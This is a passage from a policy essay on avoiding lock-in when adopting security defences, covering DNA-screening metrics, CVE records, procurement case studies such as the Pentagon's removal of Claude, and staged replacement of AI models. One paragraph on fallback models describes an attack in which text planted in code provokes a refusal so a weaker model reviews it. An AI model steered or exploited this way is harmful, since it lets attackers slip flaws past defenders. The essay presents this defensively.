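*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) recommends enforceable American requirements that build on NIST's benchmarks. A rule based on results works only if the test counts both missed dangerous orders and false alarms on harmless ones, because software that flags every order will catch every dangerous one but is useless to a DNA company.

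Wittmann and colleagues used a measure called Matthews correlation coefficient, which takes both errors into account:

MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

*TP* is the number of dangerous orders the software flags, and *FN* is the number it misses. *TN* is the number of harmless orders it lets through, and *FP* is the number it flags by mistake. A perfect tool scores 1, and one no better than chance scores about 0.

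Suppose a test contains 100 dangerous orders and 900 harmless ones:

| Tool | Dangerous orders flagged | Harmless orders flagged | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 300 | 0.41 |
| B | 90 | 9 | 0.89 |

A rule that counted only dangerous orders would rank tool A first, although tool A stops a third of legitimate customers. The coefficient ranks tool B much higher, but tool B misses ten dangerous orders, and a single miss could matter more than hundreds of false alarms. A regulator might therefore set a separate limit for each kind of error instead of combining them in one score.

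Another problem is that publishing the test could help an attacker. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants nearly all DNA companies to pass realistic tests, but with enough uncertainty that an attacker cannot easily tell which company might let an order through (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). A regulator can serve both aims by publishing what it measures and which suppliers it has approved, while keeping the test sequences and detailed scores secret. The regulator then needs independent experts to check the scores, because outsiders cannot.

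### Numbers for software flaws

Since 1999 the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme has assigned numbers, such as CVE-2025-61510, to publicly reported software flaws. People can use these numbers to check whether reports from suppliers, scanners and customers concern the same flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, adds details such as a severity score, the type of weakness and a list of affected products.

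The numbers have lasted for more than 25 years, partly because they do so little. A number does not depend on who found a flaw or how, so an AI scanner can use it as easily as a person can. The added details have been harder to keep up because they relied on human analysts, whose pace suited flaws that people found and reported. In early 2024, before AI systems were finding many flaws, NIST fell behind and left thousands of records waiting for analysis.

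AI can now find flaws much faster. The Linux kernel project patched a thousand or more flaws in a single month. If each one received a record, and an analyst spent half an hour on each record, that project alone would take about three analysts the whole month.

Records about individual products are also poorly suited to describing a weakness in a shared design. Tom's Hardware reports that OX Security's research on MCP led to at least ten CVE numbers, rated high or critical, across several products. Two suppliers had released patches, but flaws in other products remained unpatched. A customer who looked up only one of the patched products might not realise that another tool in the same office had the same problem.

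The number of records is also a poor guide to the number of flaws. Zhou and colleagues confirmed 325 flaws in MCP servers but obtained nine CVE numbers. Automated reporting makes it more important to agree on what counts as one flaw. In the AI Cyber Challenge, several systems treated five separate flaws as duplicates, and a scanner could also make the opposite mistake and report one flaw several times.

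A record for the AI era should therefore contain the identifying number, the affected versions, the evidence that the flaw exists and whether a fix is available, because any later system will need these facts. The method for scoring severity can stay open, provided the record identifies the person or model that produced the score. A stronger model could then recalculate old scores without changing the identifying numbers that other systems depend on.

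### Locking in a good design on purpose

Lock-in can also protect a good design. If every later system has to work with a secure interface, a supplier cannot easily drop the security to save money.

Forethought therefore suggests helping safer approaches succeed early, while later developers can still build on them. One of its examples is an agent built from a language model inside a harness, which may be easier for people to follow than an agent trained as a single unit. Supporters could show what the preferred approach can do, create benchmarks that reward it, or subsidise it.

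Forethought also warns that one approach may win whatever anyone does, and that large companies can outspend those who back a rival. It therefore thinks that giving a promising approach a serious chance at the start is more realistic than continuing to support one that would have succeeded by now if it were going to.

People can also be wrong about which design is safest. A harness that limits an agent to small, visible steps makes its work easy to follow, but may prevent a stronger model from finding a better solution. A regulator that required those steps could therefore reduce protection. Requiring a readable record of every action instead would preserve much of the transparency and let engineers change the steps.

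The properties most worth locking in deliberately are those that users would still want after replacing everything else in the system, such as authentication, readable records and the ability to install updates. For example, in 2024 it would have been worth requiring every remote MCP server to check who was connecting, but not worth requiring dynamic registration as the way to do it.

The people who choose what to entrench may favour their own interests. Bucknall and colleagues note that MCP's two lead maintainers hold their positions for life and have ultimate authority over the protocol. Eight companies hold most of the board seats at the foundation that looks after it. Concentrated control can help push through a security improvement, but it can also let a company block one that would harm its business. At the IETF, by contrast, a committee of randomly selected contributors appoints many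 of the leaders, and contributors can start a process to remove them. A government that plans to make a protocol compulsory should check whether hospitals and other users have any similar say in who runs it.

### A rule for each layer

Organisations can apply a different rule to each layer of a defence:

| Layer | Rule | In DNA screening | In code scanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfaces | Agree early, keep them small, and include authentication and version numbers from the start | How a company submits an order for screening and receives an answer | How a scanner obtains code and submits a finding |
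| Data formats | Agree early on the facts that any successor will need, and let users add fields | The sequence, the customer, the decision and the reason | The flaw, the affected version, the evidence and the reviewer's verdict |
| Test criteria | Agree early on what to measure, and review the tests and pass marks on fixed dates | Dangerous orders caught and harmless orders flagged | Flaws found, false alarms, and patches that cause damage |
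| Methods | Leave them open, with two exceptions | Matching, predicting function, or both | Fuzzing, any AI model and any harness |

Interfaces are the most urgent to standardise because they become harder to change with each new user. A first version can have few features, but it needs a way to introduce the next version and switch off the previous one. When organisations agree on a replacement, they should also agree on a date after which they will refuse the old version. MCP introduced its new registration method without such a date.

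Data formats can grow more gradually, since an old system can ignore a field it does not recognise. A fact that nobody recorded is much harder to recover. Organisations should therefore keep the original evidence as well as the scanner's conclusion, so that a later system can re-examine that evidence.

Test criteria need regular review because a fixed test becomes less useful as suppliers adapt to it and attackers find new methods. The people who update the tests should be independent of the suppliers. Otherwise, the company with the most popular tool may resist a test that its rivals would pass more easily.

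The first exception for methods applies when systems must use the same one to work together, as with encryption. The standard should then name a method and provide a way to replace it, a property engineers call algorithm agility.

The second exception applies when nobody can yet measure the result. For instance, a regulator may have no safe way to test whether a DNA company would stop a skilled attacker who poses as a legitimate customer. The regulator could instead require two trained people to approve every flagged order, and let the rule expire after two years unless evidence from its use justifies renewing it.

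## Buying an early defence without becoming dependent on its supplier

Open formats make it possible to replace a defence, but the agency must also be able to afford to switch and have another supplier to switch to. Both depend largely on the contract it signs at the start, when it has the most bargaining power and the least reason to think about leaving.

### How a supplier's hold forms

A supplier might offer an agency a code scanner free for a year and send engineers to connect it to the agency's code and databases. During that year, the agency's findings and its reviewers' verdicts accumulate in the supplier's own format, and staff learn the supplier's screens and settings. When the free period ends, the agency has to compare the supplier's price with a rival's price plus the cost of switching.

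Suppose two equally good scanners normally cost $500,000 a year, and an agency that got its first year of one free would have to spend $900,000 to switch to the other. Over the next three years the rival would cost the agency $2.4 million, including the switch, so the first supplier can charge up to $800,000 a year before leaving becomes cheaper. The free year saved the agency $500,000, but the higher prices could cost it an extra $900,000 over those three years.

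The agency could prevent this by fixing the renewal price before it accepts the free year. That would not help if a much better scanner appeared, because switching to it would still cost $900,000. The agency therefore also needs terms that make switching cheaper.

### Microsoft's free security upgrades

In 2021 President Biden asked technology companies to help protect the US government after a series of cyberattacks. In one, Russian hackers had exploited a flaw in a Microsoft product to steal documents from several agencies. Microsoft pledged $150 million in technical services and offered federal customers its advanced security tools free for up to a year. The tools came with the G5 licence, which retailed for nearly 60% more than the G3 licence many federal employees used.

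The investigative news organisation ProPublica interviewed eight former Microsoft employees who had worked on the offer. It reported in 2024 that salespeople had tried for years to sell G5 to agencies, many of which already paid other companies for some of the same functions. An earlier free trial of a single tool had attracted fewer users than Microsoft wanted. This time the company sent consultants into the agencies to install the products and train staff, which former salespeople said would make the upgrades "sticky". A vice president asked for forecasts of which customers would start paying when the offer ended.

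According to the former salespeople, every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer, including all the military branches, began paying for G5 at renewal in 2022 and 2023. The salespeople had also advised agencies to save money by cancelling rival products that G5 made redundant. Agencies that did so had fewer alternatives at renewal.

In a later article, ProPublica described a 2024 document from the agency that runs the Defense Department's IT. It gave Microsoft a $5.2 million order without competition, on the grounds that switching "would result in additional time, effort, costs, and performance impacts". (The $5.2 million was the value of the order, not the cost of leaving.)

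Existing use can influence security approval too. In 2024 federal reviewers said they lacked confidence in assessing the overall security of a Microsoft cloud service for government, according to the Washington Examiner's *Biden officials who backed Microsoft software breached by China*. They authorised it anyway, and wrote that refusing would affect agencies already using it.

Microsoft told ProPublica that its "sole goal" had been to meet an urgent government request, that agencies were free to choose other suppliers, and that they kept the upgrades because the products performed well. The Defense Department said it had tested several suppliers' products and that the upgrade was crucial to its security. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and one who gave his name now works for a competitor. Their accounts are good evidence of what Microsoft's sales teams intended, but not of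 how many agencies would have chosen G5 in an open competition. The renewals don't settle that either, because customers renew both when they are satisfied and when they are locked in.

The agencies also had a good reason to accept. Those with the cheaper licence lacked features that might have alerted them to the Russian intrusion, and a normal purchase would have taken longer. They could have taken the free year and still asked for a fixed renewal price and help leaving. US rules already require a written agreement when a company donates services. The agreement is meant to stop the donor from demanding payment for those services later, and it does not limit what the company can charge once the donation ends.

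In 2024 Microsoft also offered rural hospitals a free year of comparable tools. A small hospital has far less bargaining power at renewal than the Defense Department.

### EINSTEIN and the cost of vague requirements

A government can also become dependent on a defence it runs itself. EINSTEIN is a US system that monitors traffic between civilian agencies' networks and the internet. The first version, in 2003, only collected records of the traffic. A 2009 version compared traffic with signatures (patterns from known attacks), and a 2013 version could block some of the attacks it detected. The Department of Homeland Security had spent more than $1.2 billion on the wider programme by the end of the 2014 financial year, and expected the total to reach about $5.7 billion by 2018.

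GAO's *Information Security* (2016) compared EINSTEIN's signatures with 489 published vulnerabilities in five common programs, including Adobe Acrobat and Internet Explorer. The signatures gave at least some coverage of 29, or about 6%, though the review did not test the system with live attacks. EINSTEIN did better against the 12 advanced threats checked, with reasonable coverage of eight and partial coverage of four. But it could detect only attacks for which it had a signature. It did not look for departures from normal traffic, a method that can catch some new attacks.

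Officials replied that they had always intended EINSTEIN to rely on signatures and to add a basic layer to agencies' own defences. However, most of its signatures were also available in commercial products, and officials acknowledged that many agencies' own systems probably had more signatures than EINSTEIN did. It may have added little for those agencies, while smaller agencies with weak detection of their own depended on it more.

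Some of the trouble came from omissions in DHS's requirements. The tool for managing signatures could not record CVE numbers because nobody had asked for that feature during development. GAO gave this limitation as one reason for the gaps in coverage. DHS also had no measure of how well EINSTEIN detected or stopped intrusions, so it could not describe the value the system provided. Without such a measure, an agency cannot tell whether a system is worth renewing.

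DHS also lost many of the lessons from early use. It believed it had sent 74 warnings to five agencies in the 2014 financial year, but the agencies had records of only 56. They considered 31 of these timely and useful. DHS asked for feedback on 36 warnings and received it on 15. A contract can prevent this loss by requiring a verdict on every warning.

DHS did change one part of the design before that part was widely deployed. It had planned to install government equipment inside internet providers' networks to block attacks, but in 2012 it decided this would cost too much. It instead began buying blocking as a service from the providers, hoping they would compete to improve it. By the time of GAO's review, only 5 of the 23 agencies required to use EINSTEIN's detection were receiving the blocking service.

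DHS has been replacing EINSTEIN in parts. About 20 years after the programme's first version, CISA, part of DHS, used its budget request for 2024 to propose moving EINSTEIN's analysis and information sharing to a new Cyber Analytics and Data System, while the older detection and blocking functions continued.

### Early access to AI models

AI companies now offer defenders early access to models that could also help attackers. As Ee and Kraprayoon describe, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a small group, including Apple, the security company CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, access to its Mythos model to find and fix flaws in their own code. OpenAI preferred wider access with graduated safeguards. Its trusted-access programme offered qualifying defenders different levels of access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with enhanced cyber abilities. OpenAI also proposed extending the programme to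 allied democracies over time, while Glasswing's first members were mostly large American firms.

Defenders have a strong reason to accept the offer. If they repair a flaw before attackers have similar models, they are protected from anyone who finds it later. Refusing the offer because of a possible bill next year would leave that flaw open.

Whether the offer creates dependence is a matter of what the defender builds around it:

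| What the defender receives | Likely dependence |
|---|---|
| A verified report of a flaw, or a patch | Almost none, because both keep their value whichever model produced them |
| Free credits for a single scan of old code | Little, because the work ends with the scan |
| Free credits for a scan that every software release must pass | More, because releases stop if the credits run out and nobody has a budget |
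| A history of findings kept in the supplier's own system | High, unless the defender can export it |
| Engineers from the supplier who install and run the tool | High, unless the defender's staff learn to do without them |
| A restricted model with no comparable rival | High until a rival appears, because the supplier decides who may use it |

The last kind of dependence can end quickly, as it did when other models overtook Mythos Preview within months. Until then, an agency without access, such as CISA in April, could not buy an equivalent elsewhere. Restricted access also makes it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims, so buyers should test the model on their own code before building anything permanent around it.

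Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that governments, besides giving out access, pay for teams of engineers to work alongside staff at hospitals and water companies, as the data company Palantir does with its defence customers. Microsoft's consultants did similar work, and former salespeople thought that was why agencies were unlikely to leave. A government that funds such teams could employ the engineers itself or hire them from a company that does not sell the tool, so that they have no reason to make it harder to remove.

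### Removing a model already in use

In 2026, the Pentagon had to remove Anthropic's widely used Claude models after a dispute over the contract, not the models' quality. Anthropic insisted on limiting mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted software it could use for "all lawful purposes". By the time negotiations failed, the military and its other suppliers had built Claude deeply into their systems, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

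On 27 February President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave them six months to do so, WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems* reports. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. He gave Anthropic the same six months to hand its services over to another provider, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Bars Anthropic Products From Agencies, Contractors* (2026).

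The Pentagon found a replacement supplier within hours. OpenAI announced a deal for classified systems the same day, though it later had to amend the agreement, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Switching was slower. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic products then used in operations in Iran.

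On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved. All the work on Maven, a Palantir platform that the military uses to analyse intelligence, had moved months earlier. On 5 October, just over seven months after the order, news came that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August but was late because Claude was in several systems, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*.

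The courts did not reverse the change. On 27 August, a federal judge struck down the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*), but the ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). Michael had explained that there were two designations under different laws, and on 25 September an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in the other case (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*).

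Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster. *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Palantir's technology chief said the change had not hampered operations. Both had reasons to describe the change favourably, since Michael was defending his department's policy and Palantir supplies Maven.

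Even so, the case suggests that a determined customer can replace a model in months if several rival suppliers want the work. Most buyers of AI-based defences are in a weaker position. A hospital has fewer engineers than the Pentagon, and suppliers would not compete as hard for its business.

The delay also shows why a buyer needs a list of everywhere it uses a model, including inside other companies' products. In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to search their systems and remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). A buyer that kept this list from the start could skip much of the search.

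Michael said that, whatever the merits of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model, because that model might have fallen behind its rivals. At the end of August, the department added Grok and ChatGPT to its general AI portal, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

A buyer can also lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to its contract. CISA was running its pilot with Anthropic's Mythos that summer while the courts were still deciding whether the government could order agencies to cut ties with the company.

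### Contract terms and what they cost

Each of these terms makes it easier to leave, but a supplier will usually want something in return.

| Term | What the buyer gains | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Export of all findings, evidence and verdicts in an open format | A new supplier can start with the old records | Development work, which the supplier will charge for |
| Ownership of tests and logs | The buyer can try rivals on the same cases | A higher price if the supplier cannot use the data to improve its product |
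| A renewal price fixed at the start | The supplier cannot take advantage of the cost of leaving | A smaller introductory discount |
| A short term with options to extend | The buyer can leave when a better system appears | No discount for a long commitment, and more frequent purchasing work |
| A second qualified supplier | The buyer has somewhere to go | More fees, approvals and training |
| A yearly exit rehearsal | The buyer learns how long a move would really take | Staff time and some disruption |
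| Continued service and help during a handover | The buyer stays protected during a dispute | A fee for keeping people available |

In the earlier example, moving cost $900,000. If these terms cut that to $300,000, the most the first supplier could charge before the agency had reason to leave would fall from $800,000 a year to $600,000, saving the agency up to $600,000 over three years. Terms costing $250,000 would pay for themselves even if the supplier would have used only half of its power to raise prices.

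The terms are worth more if they also help the agency adopt a better system. In the two-period calculation, with its original values, lowering the chance of getting stuck by one percentage point was worth $80,000, so terms that lowered it from 20% to 15% would be worth $400,000 for that benefit alone.

Keeping a second supplier is probably the most expensive term, but the agency could give that supplier as little as a tenth of the code. That would be enough to complete its security approval, connect it to the agency's systems and give some staff experience of using it. The two suppliers should also use models from different developers. The Pentagon used Claude through Palantir's platform, so a second platform built on Claude would not have protected it in the dispute. If the budget allows only one supplier, the agency can at least test a rival on the agency's own cases before each renewal.

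To rehearse an exit, the agency can export one team's records, load them into the rival's system and have the team use it for a week. Staff then record what failed to transfer and how long the work took. If one team needs three weeks to prepare, a 30-day notice period is too short for the whole organisation. The Pentagon's six months was too short even with a presidential order.

A buyer can prevent some disputes by agreeing with the supplier, before installation, on what it may do with the model, whether the supplier can change those rules, and how long service will continue if they disagree. The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about permitted uses after Claude was already part of military systems. Permitted uses matter for defences too, because a supplier's safeguards may stop the model from analysing an attack program or producing an input that proves a flaw.

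The buyer should also write down how it will judge whether the defence is worth keeping. GAO's 2026 assessment lists options that include evaluating AI security tools for the value they add, checking their output before and during deployment, and keeping staff skilled in current security practice. Skilled staff let the buyer work without the supplier for a while, which helps it negotiate.

### US guidance on buying AI

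The main federal guidance is memorandum M-25-22, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It directs agencies to guard against dependence on one supplier with terms on knowledge transfer, data and model portability, and clear pricing. It also requires suppliers to get explicit consent before training commercial AI on an agency's non-public data. These requirements cover much of the first three rows of the table. Agencies still have to decide whether to pay for a second supplier or an exit rehearsal.

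The memorandum does not apply to AI in national security systems, so it would not have governed the Pentagon's classified use of Claude. It does apply to civilian agencies such as CISA, but such guidance can change quickly. M-25-22 replaced a memorandum that the previous administration had issued only about six months earlier. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget was still building on M-25-22, issuing further rules for buying language models. An agency signing a contract a year after that should confirm that M-25-22 still applies, and should write the protections into the contract so that they survive a change in guidance.

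Hospitals and small water companies can rarely negotiate such terms alone. Ee and Kraprayoon suggest that governments commit to buying defensive tools that meet set performance thresholds, to encourage companies to develop them. A government that does this could require data export and a fixed renewal price, and let smaller organisations buy on the same terms.

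## Building a defence that can be replaced, and knowing when to retire it

A good contract lets an agency leave its supplier, but leaving is practical only if engineers have built the system so that others can take it apart. Most of this work is easiest before launch, while the defence has few users.

### Separate the parts

In *Design Rules* (2000), the business scholars Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark explained why the computer industry came to build machines from modules, parts that designers can change without redesigning the rest. Interfaces specify what passes between modules. Baldwin and Clark treated each module as an option, because engineers can try a new version and go back to the old one if the new one is worse.

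Suppose a code scanner has four parts, and a new version of each is equally likely to be 10 points better or 10 points worse than the old one. If the agency has to accept or reject all four together, it gains 7.5 points on average. If it can decide on each part separately, it gains an average of 5 points per part, or 20 in total. In Baldwin and Clark's model, where outcomes follow a bell curve instead, splitting a design into *n* equal modules multiplies the option value by √*n*, so four modules double it.

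An AI-based defence can have four main modules:

| Part | What it contains | Interface |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI model and the instructions written for it | It receives a task with evidence and returns a result in an agreed format |
| Tools | Programs that build code, run tests and search files | Each tool has a name, fixed inputs and a logged result |
| Rules | Permissions and the conditions for accepting a patch | A file that the harness reads and the model cannot edit |
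| Records | Findings, evidence, reviewers' verdicts and logs | An open format that people can read without the scanner |

Instructions written for one model often work badly with another, so they belong with the model. Zhang and colleagues report that five of the seven finalist systems in the AI Cyber Challenge used LiteLLM, a software layer that can send requests to several companies' models. Such a layer makes it easy to call another model, but engineers still have to check how well that model does the job.

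Cryptographic software already works in a similar way. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that an application can call a separate library to encrypt data, while an administrator's policy determines which algorithms the library may use. The policy can forbid new encryption with triple DES but still let people decrypt old files. An agency could likewise stop an old scanner from creating records but keep the existing ones readable. For old systems that nobody can safely alter, the paper suggests handling encryption in a gateway outside the system.

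Separating the parts takes extra design work before launch, and the parts may still depend on one another in ways the interfaces hide. Shi and colleagues found that two groups of agents in their patching system had been catching each other's mistakes. Engineers therefore have to retest the whole system after changing any part.

### Make algorithms and models exchangeable

Cryptographers have long experience of replacing parts of working systems. Housley (2015), in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms*, tells designers to assume that every algorithm will eventually become too weak. A protocol should therefore identify the algorithm in use, and its designers should list the required algorithms in a separate document, so that they can update the list without rewriting the protocol. Ideally, every product supports two sets of algorithms,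 so that a second is already in place if the first fails. WEP, the early Wi-Fi encryption method, was much harder to replace because it offered only one and its designers had fitted many other details of the protocol around it.

An agency can apply the same rules to AI models. It should record which model version produced each finding, and keep the list of approved models separate from the rules for exchanging findings.

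The largest current test of this approach is the move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Web connections usually begin with the two ends agreeing on a secret key, which a powerful enough quantum computer could work out. An eavesdropper can record traffic now and hope to decrypt it later. Cloudflare (2025), a company that carries traffic for many websites, describes testing two new methods with Chrome in 2019, each combined with an established method called X25519. Researchers later broke one of the new methods, but X25519 still protected those connections from attackers without quantum computers. The test also showed that many users' systems failed when the browser's first message was too long to fit in one packet, so engineers could start fixing the problem.

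By April 2026, more than 65% of human traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption (Cloudflare, 2026). Only 12.8% of origin servers, the machines that hold the websites themselves, supported it, according to Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit in *Automatic Key Exchange*. Ristic (2026), in *Post-quantum key establishment, ten years later*, gives a similar figure of 11% for August, when the IETF published the last document needed to standardise the method. Browsers probably moved faster because a few companies update most of them automatically, while origin servers have many separate owners.

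This work remains even when algorithms are exchangeable. Housley reports that the move from the SHA-1 algorithm to its successor, SHA-256, took more than five years after the specifications appeared, although developers wrote the code fairly promptly. Many suppliers held the new algorithm for their next major release, administrators then had to change their settings, and infrastructure providers waited until all their customers were ready. According to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*, Cloudflare now aims to complete its own post-quantum move by 2029, and a US executive order sets a deadline of 2030.

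Organisations that combine an old method with a new one may also need a second transition later to remove the old one, as Barker and colleagues point out. An agency that requires both its old and new models to approve each patch would face the same extra step.

### Stop attackers from choosing the weaker option

Every additional option adds code that engineers must maintain and gives attackers more ways to break in. In a downgrade attack, an attacker interferes while two systems are choosing a method, so that they settle on a weak one both still support. Housley's main remedy is to protect the negotiation so that the systems can detect tampering with the list of options. But this protection relies on an algorithm too, and an attacker who can break that algorithm can still influence the choice.

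Ahmad and colleagues give the example of a server with two certificates that prove its identity, one ordinary and one post-quantum. An attacker with a quantum computer could block the post-quantum offer and then forge the ordinary certificate. Cloudflare plans to let customers refuse ordinary certificates from any server that it knows has the new kind. It also warns that after turning off the old method, organisations must change any passwords and access tokens that the method had exposed.

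Keeping an older model as a fallback can weaken an AI-based defence. Suppose a scanner sends code to an older model whenever the new one refuses a request. An attacker could add text to the code that provokes a refusal, so that the weaker model examines it. The scanner's operator could instead hold such code for a person to review. The operator should also log every use of the older model and set a date for removing it.

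Housley adds that rarely used code tends to contain undiscovered bugs. He recommends measuring which options people use and removing the rest. For most agencies, two well-tested models are probably safer than eight that engineers seldom check.

### Use the mechanisms for change regularly

A protocol can be designed to allow changes and still be impossible to change in practice, as the designers of TLS 1.3 discovered when inspection devices blocked it. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) describes a way to find such faults early.

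When a browser connects to a website, it lists the options it supports, and the server should ignore any it does not recognise. GREASE reserves values that will never have a meaning, and browsers add some of them to their lists at random. Server software that rejects unknown options then fails immediately, so its developer can fix the fault before many people install the software.

If a browser picked a different value for every connection, an automatic retry might succeed and hide the fault. Benjamin therefore suggests balancing random choices with some consistency, for example by keeping the same arrangement throughout a software release. Browsers should also not retry with GREASE switched off, because that could hide the fault too.

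An agency could add a meaningless field to some of the findings it sends to other organisations. If a hospital's dashboard rejects those findings, the hospital can fix the dashboard before an important new field arrives. Adding the field takes little work, but somebody has to deal with the failures it causes.

Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, caution that GREASE exercises only a small part of what a real change would need, and they think real and frequent use works better. Email depends on header lines for basic delivery, and people often introduce new kinds, so mail programs have to cope with headers they do not recognise. By contrast, the designers of the TLS field for a website's name left room for other kinds of name, but nobody ever standardised one, and developers handled the field so inconsistently that engineers have given up on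 extending it.

Thomson and Pauly also recommend giving a protocol fewer extension points, writing down what will never change, and reporting errors automatically. For an AI-based defence, changing the model is the equivalent of actually using those extension points. An agency could run all of one day's work through its second model each month, which would take some staff time and might make that day's results slightly worse.

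Their advice doesn't fully apply to security systems, which often block unfamiliar things on purpose. A scanner can safely ignore an unknown field in a report from an authenticated partner, but it should refuse an unknown command.

### Keep what outlives the system

Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's System/360 computers, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that the first version of a new kind of system is usually barely usable. He advised managers to "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow." He compared the first version to the pilot plant that chemical engineers build before a full-sized factory.

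In the 1995 edition, Brooks withdrew this advice as too simple. It had assumed that people specify, build and test a whole system in a single sequence. He now preferred to start with a simple version that ran from end to end, let users try it, and then add to it or replace its parts.

An agency can use both ideas. It should expect to discard the model and much of the harness, and keep whatever helps it to choose and build the next system:

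| What to keep | What it should contain | Use in the next system |
|---|---|---|
| Incident records | What happened, what the defence did and how people responded | They show failures that no test anticipated |
| Labelled cases | The code, an input that triggers the flaw, the correct verdict and a good repair | Engineers can compare systems on the same work |
| Acceptance tests | Each condition and its pass mark | The agency can judge a new supplier without writing new rules |
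| User requirements | The results that reviewers and software owners need | Designers can meet the need in a different way |

Labelled cases can outlast the systems built around them. In 2026, Team Atlanta could still test new agents on the AI Cyber Challenge's vulnerabilities, although the contest's own systems had become hard to use.

The main drawback is the time reviewers spend recording their reasons. Five extra minutes on each of 40 warnings a week adds up to more than three hours. The collection also needs new cases regularly, because a set that every model solves cannot be used to pick the best one.

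### Replace in stages

Cloudflare's post-quantum work is a detailed example of a staged replacement. When Cloudflare connects to an origin server, it has to guess which method of agreeing on a key the server will accept. It used to guess X25519 every time, and a server that wanted something else had to ask it to start again. Guessing the post-quantum method every time would have broken some connections, since about 0.34% of servers in an earlier Cloudflare study could not handle it. Ahmad and colleagues describe what the company does instead:

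1. It tests each method on the server separately, away from live traffic.
2. It chooses the strongest method that works and uses it for a small share of the traffic.
3. It monitors failures and retries, and goes back to the old method if retries rise above the server's usual rate.
4. It tests every server again each day, because owners change their equipment.

Among the websites that Cloudflare had tested, the share of connections needing a retry fell from about 52% to 3.7%.

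An agency can replace a defence in much the same way. It first runs the new system in shadow mode alongside the old one. It then moves one function at a time, starting with those whose mistakes are easiest to undo. Before each move, engineers rehearse switching back. The old system must be able to read anything the new one writes, so the agency may need to save records in both formats for a while.

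During this period the agency pays for two systems, and its reviewers have more results to check. Changing models halfway through a task adds another cost. Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for text it has already stored for one model, but another model cannot use the stored copy. Engineers can avoid this cost by waiting until a task is finished before changing models.

### Example: a new model in a patching system

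Suppose an agency's patching system uses model A, and a stronger model B comes out. The agency has 200 unpublished, labelled vulnerabilities from its own code and model A's results on them. Engineers remove the parts of the harness that only model A needed and run model B on the same cases. Experts then review every patch that passes the automatic tests.

| Measure | Model A | Model B | Threshold for model B |
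|---|---|---|---|
| Correct repairs | 110 of 200 | 134 of 200 | A lead too large to be chance |
| Wrong patches among those that passed the tests | 28 of 138 (20%) | 22 of 156 (14%) | At most 15% |
| Model fees per correct repair | $5.45 | $5.97 | At most $8 |
| Forbidden actions that succeeded in 50 attempts | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To check whether the lead could be chance, the agency counts only the cases on which the models differ. Suppose model B repaired 40 that model A did not, and model A repaired 16 that model B did not. If the models were equally good, the gap between those two numbers would usually be less than

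2√(40 + 16) ≈ 15

The actual gap is 24, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Engineers should also look at the 16 cases that only model A repaired. If most come from one project, the agency could keep model A for that project until it finds out why.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. Even if 6% of forbidden actions could succeed, 50 attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. So the agency should also inspect the harness's blocking rules directly.

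The test costs about $800 in model fees. Reviewing model B's 156 patches would take nearly three person-weeks at the rate that Zhang and colleagues' experts worked. The agency then moves to live use:

1. For four weeks, both models write a patch for every new flaw, but software owners receive only model A's. Reviewers judge both without knowing which model wrote them. Model B continues if they reject no more of its patches than of model A's.
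2. Engineers rehearse a return to model A. It must take less than an hour and lose no records.
3. Model B writes the next 50 live patches, while model A still diagnoses the flaws and judges the finished patches. The agency returns to model A if owners have to undo three or more of the 50.
4. Model B takes over diagnosis and then judging. Engineers repeat the test on the labelled cases after each change.
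5. The agency removes model A 30 days after the final change.

The limit of three comes from the record of model A, whose patches owners had to undo 2% of the time. If model B is equally good, there is about an 8% chance that three or more of its first 50 patches will fail, so a false alarm is unlikely. If model B's true failure rate is 10%, the rule has about an 89% chance of catching it.

### Set retirement rules before launch

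People find it easier to agree on when to retire a defence if they decide before anyone's job or reputation depends on it. An agency can set three rules at the start.

The first is an expiry date. For example, approval might end after 18 months unless a named official renews it based on new test results. The official should not manage the team that runs the defence. Expiry should force a decision without automatically switching off protection, because an old defence may still be better than none. To stop renewal from becoming routine, the agency could allow one six-month extension and require its head to justify any further extensions in writing.

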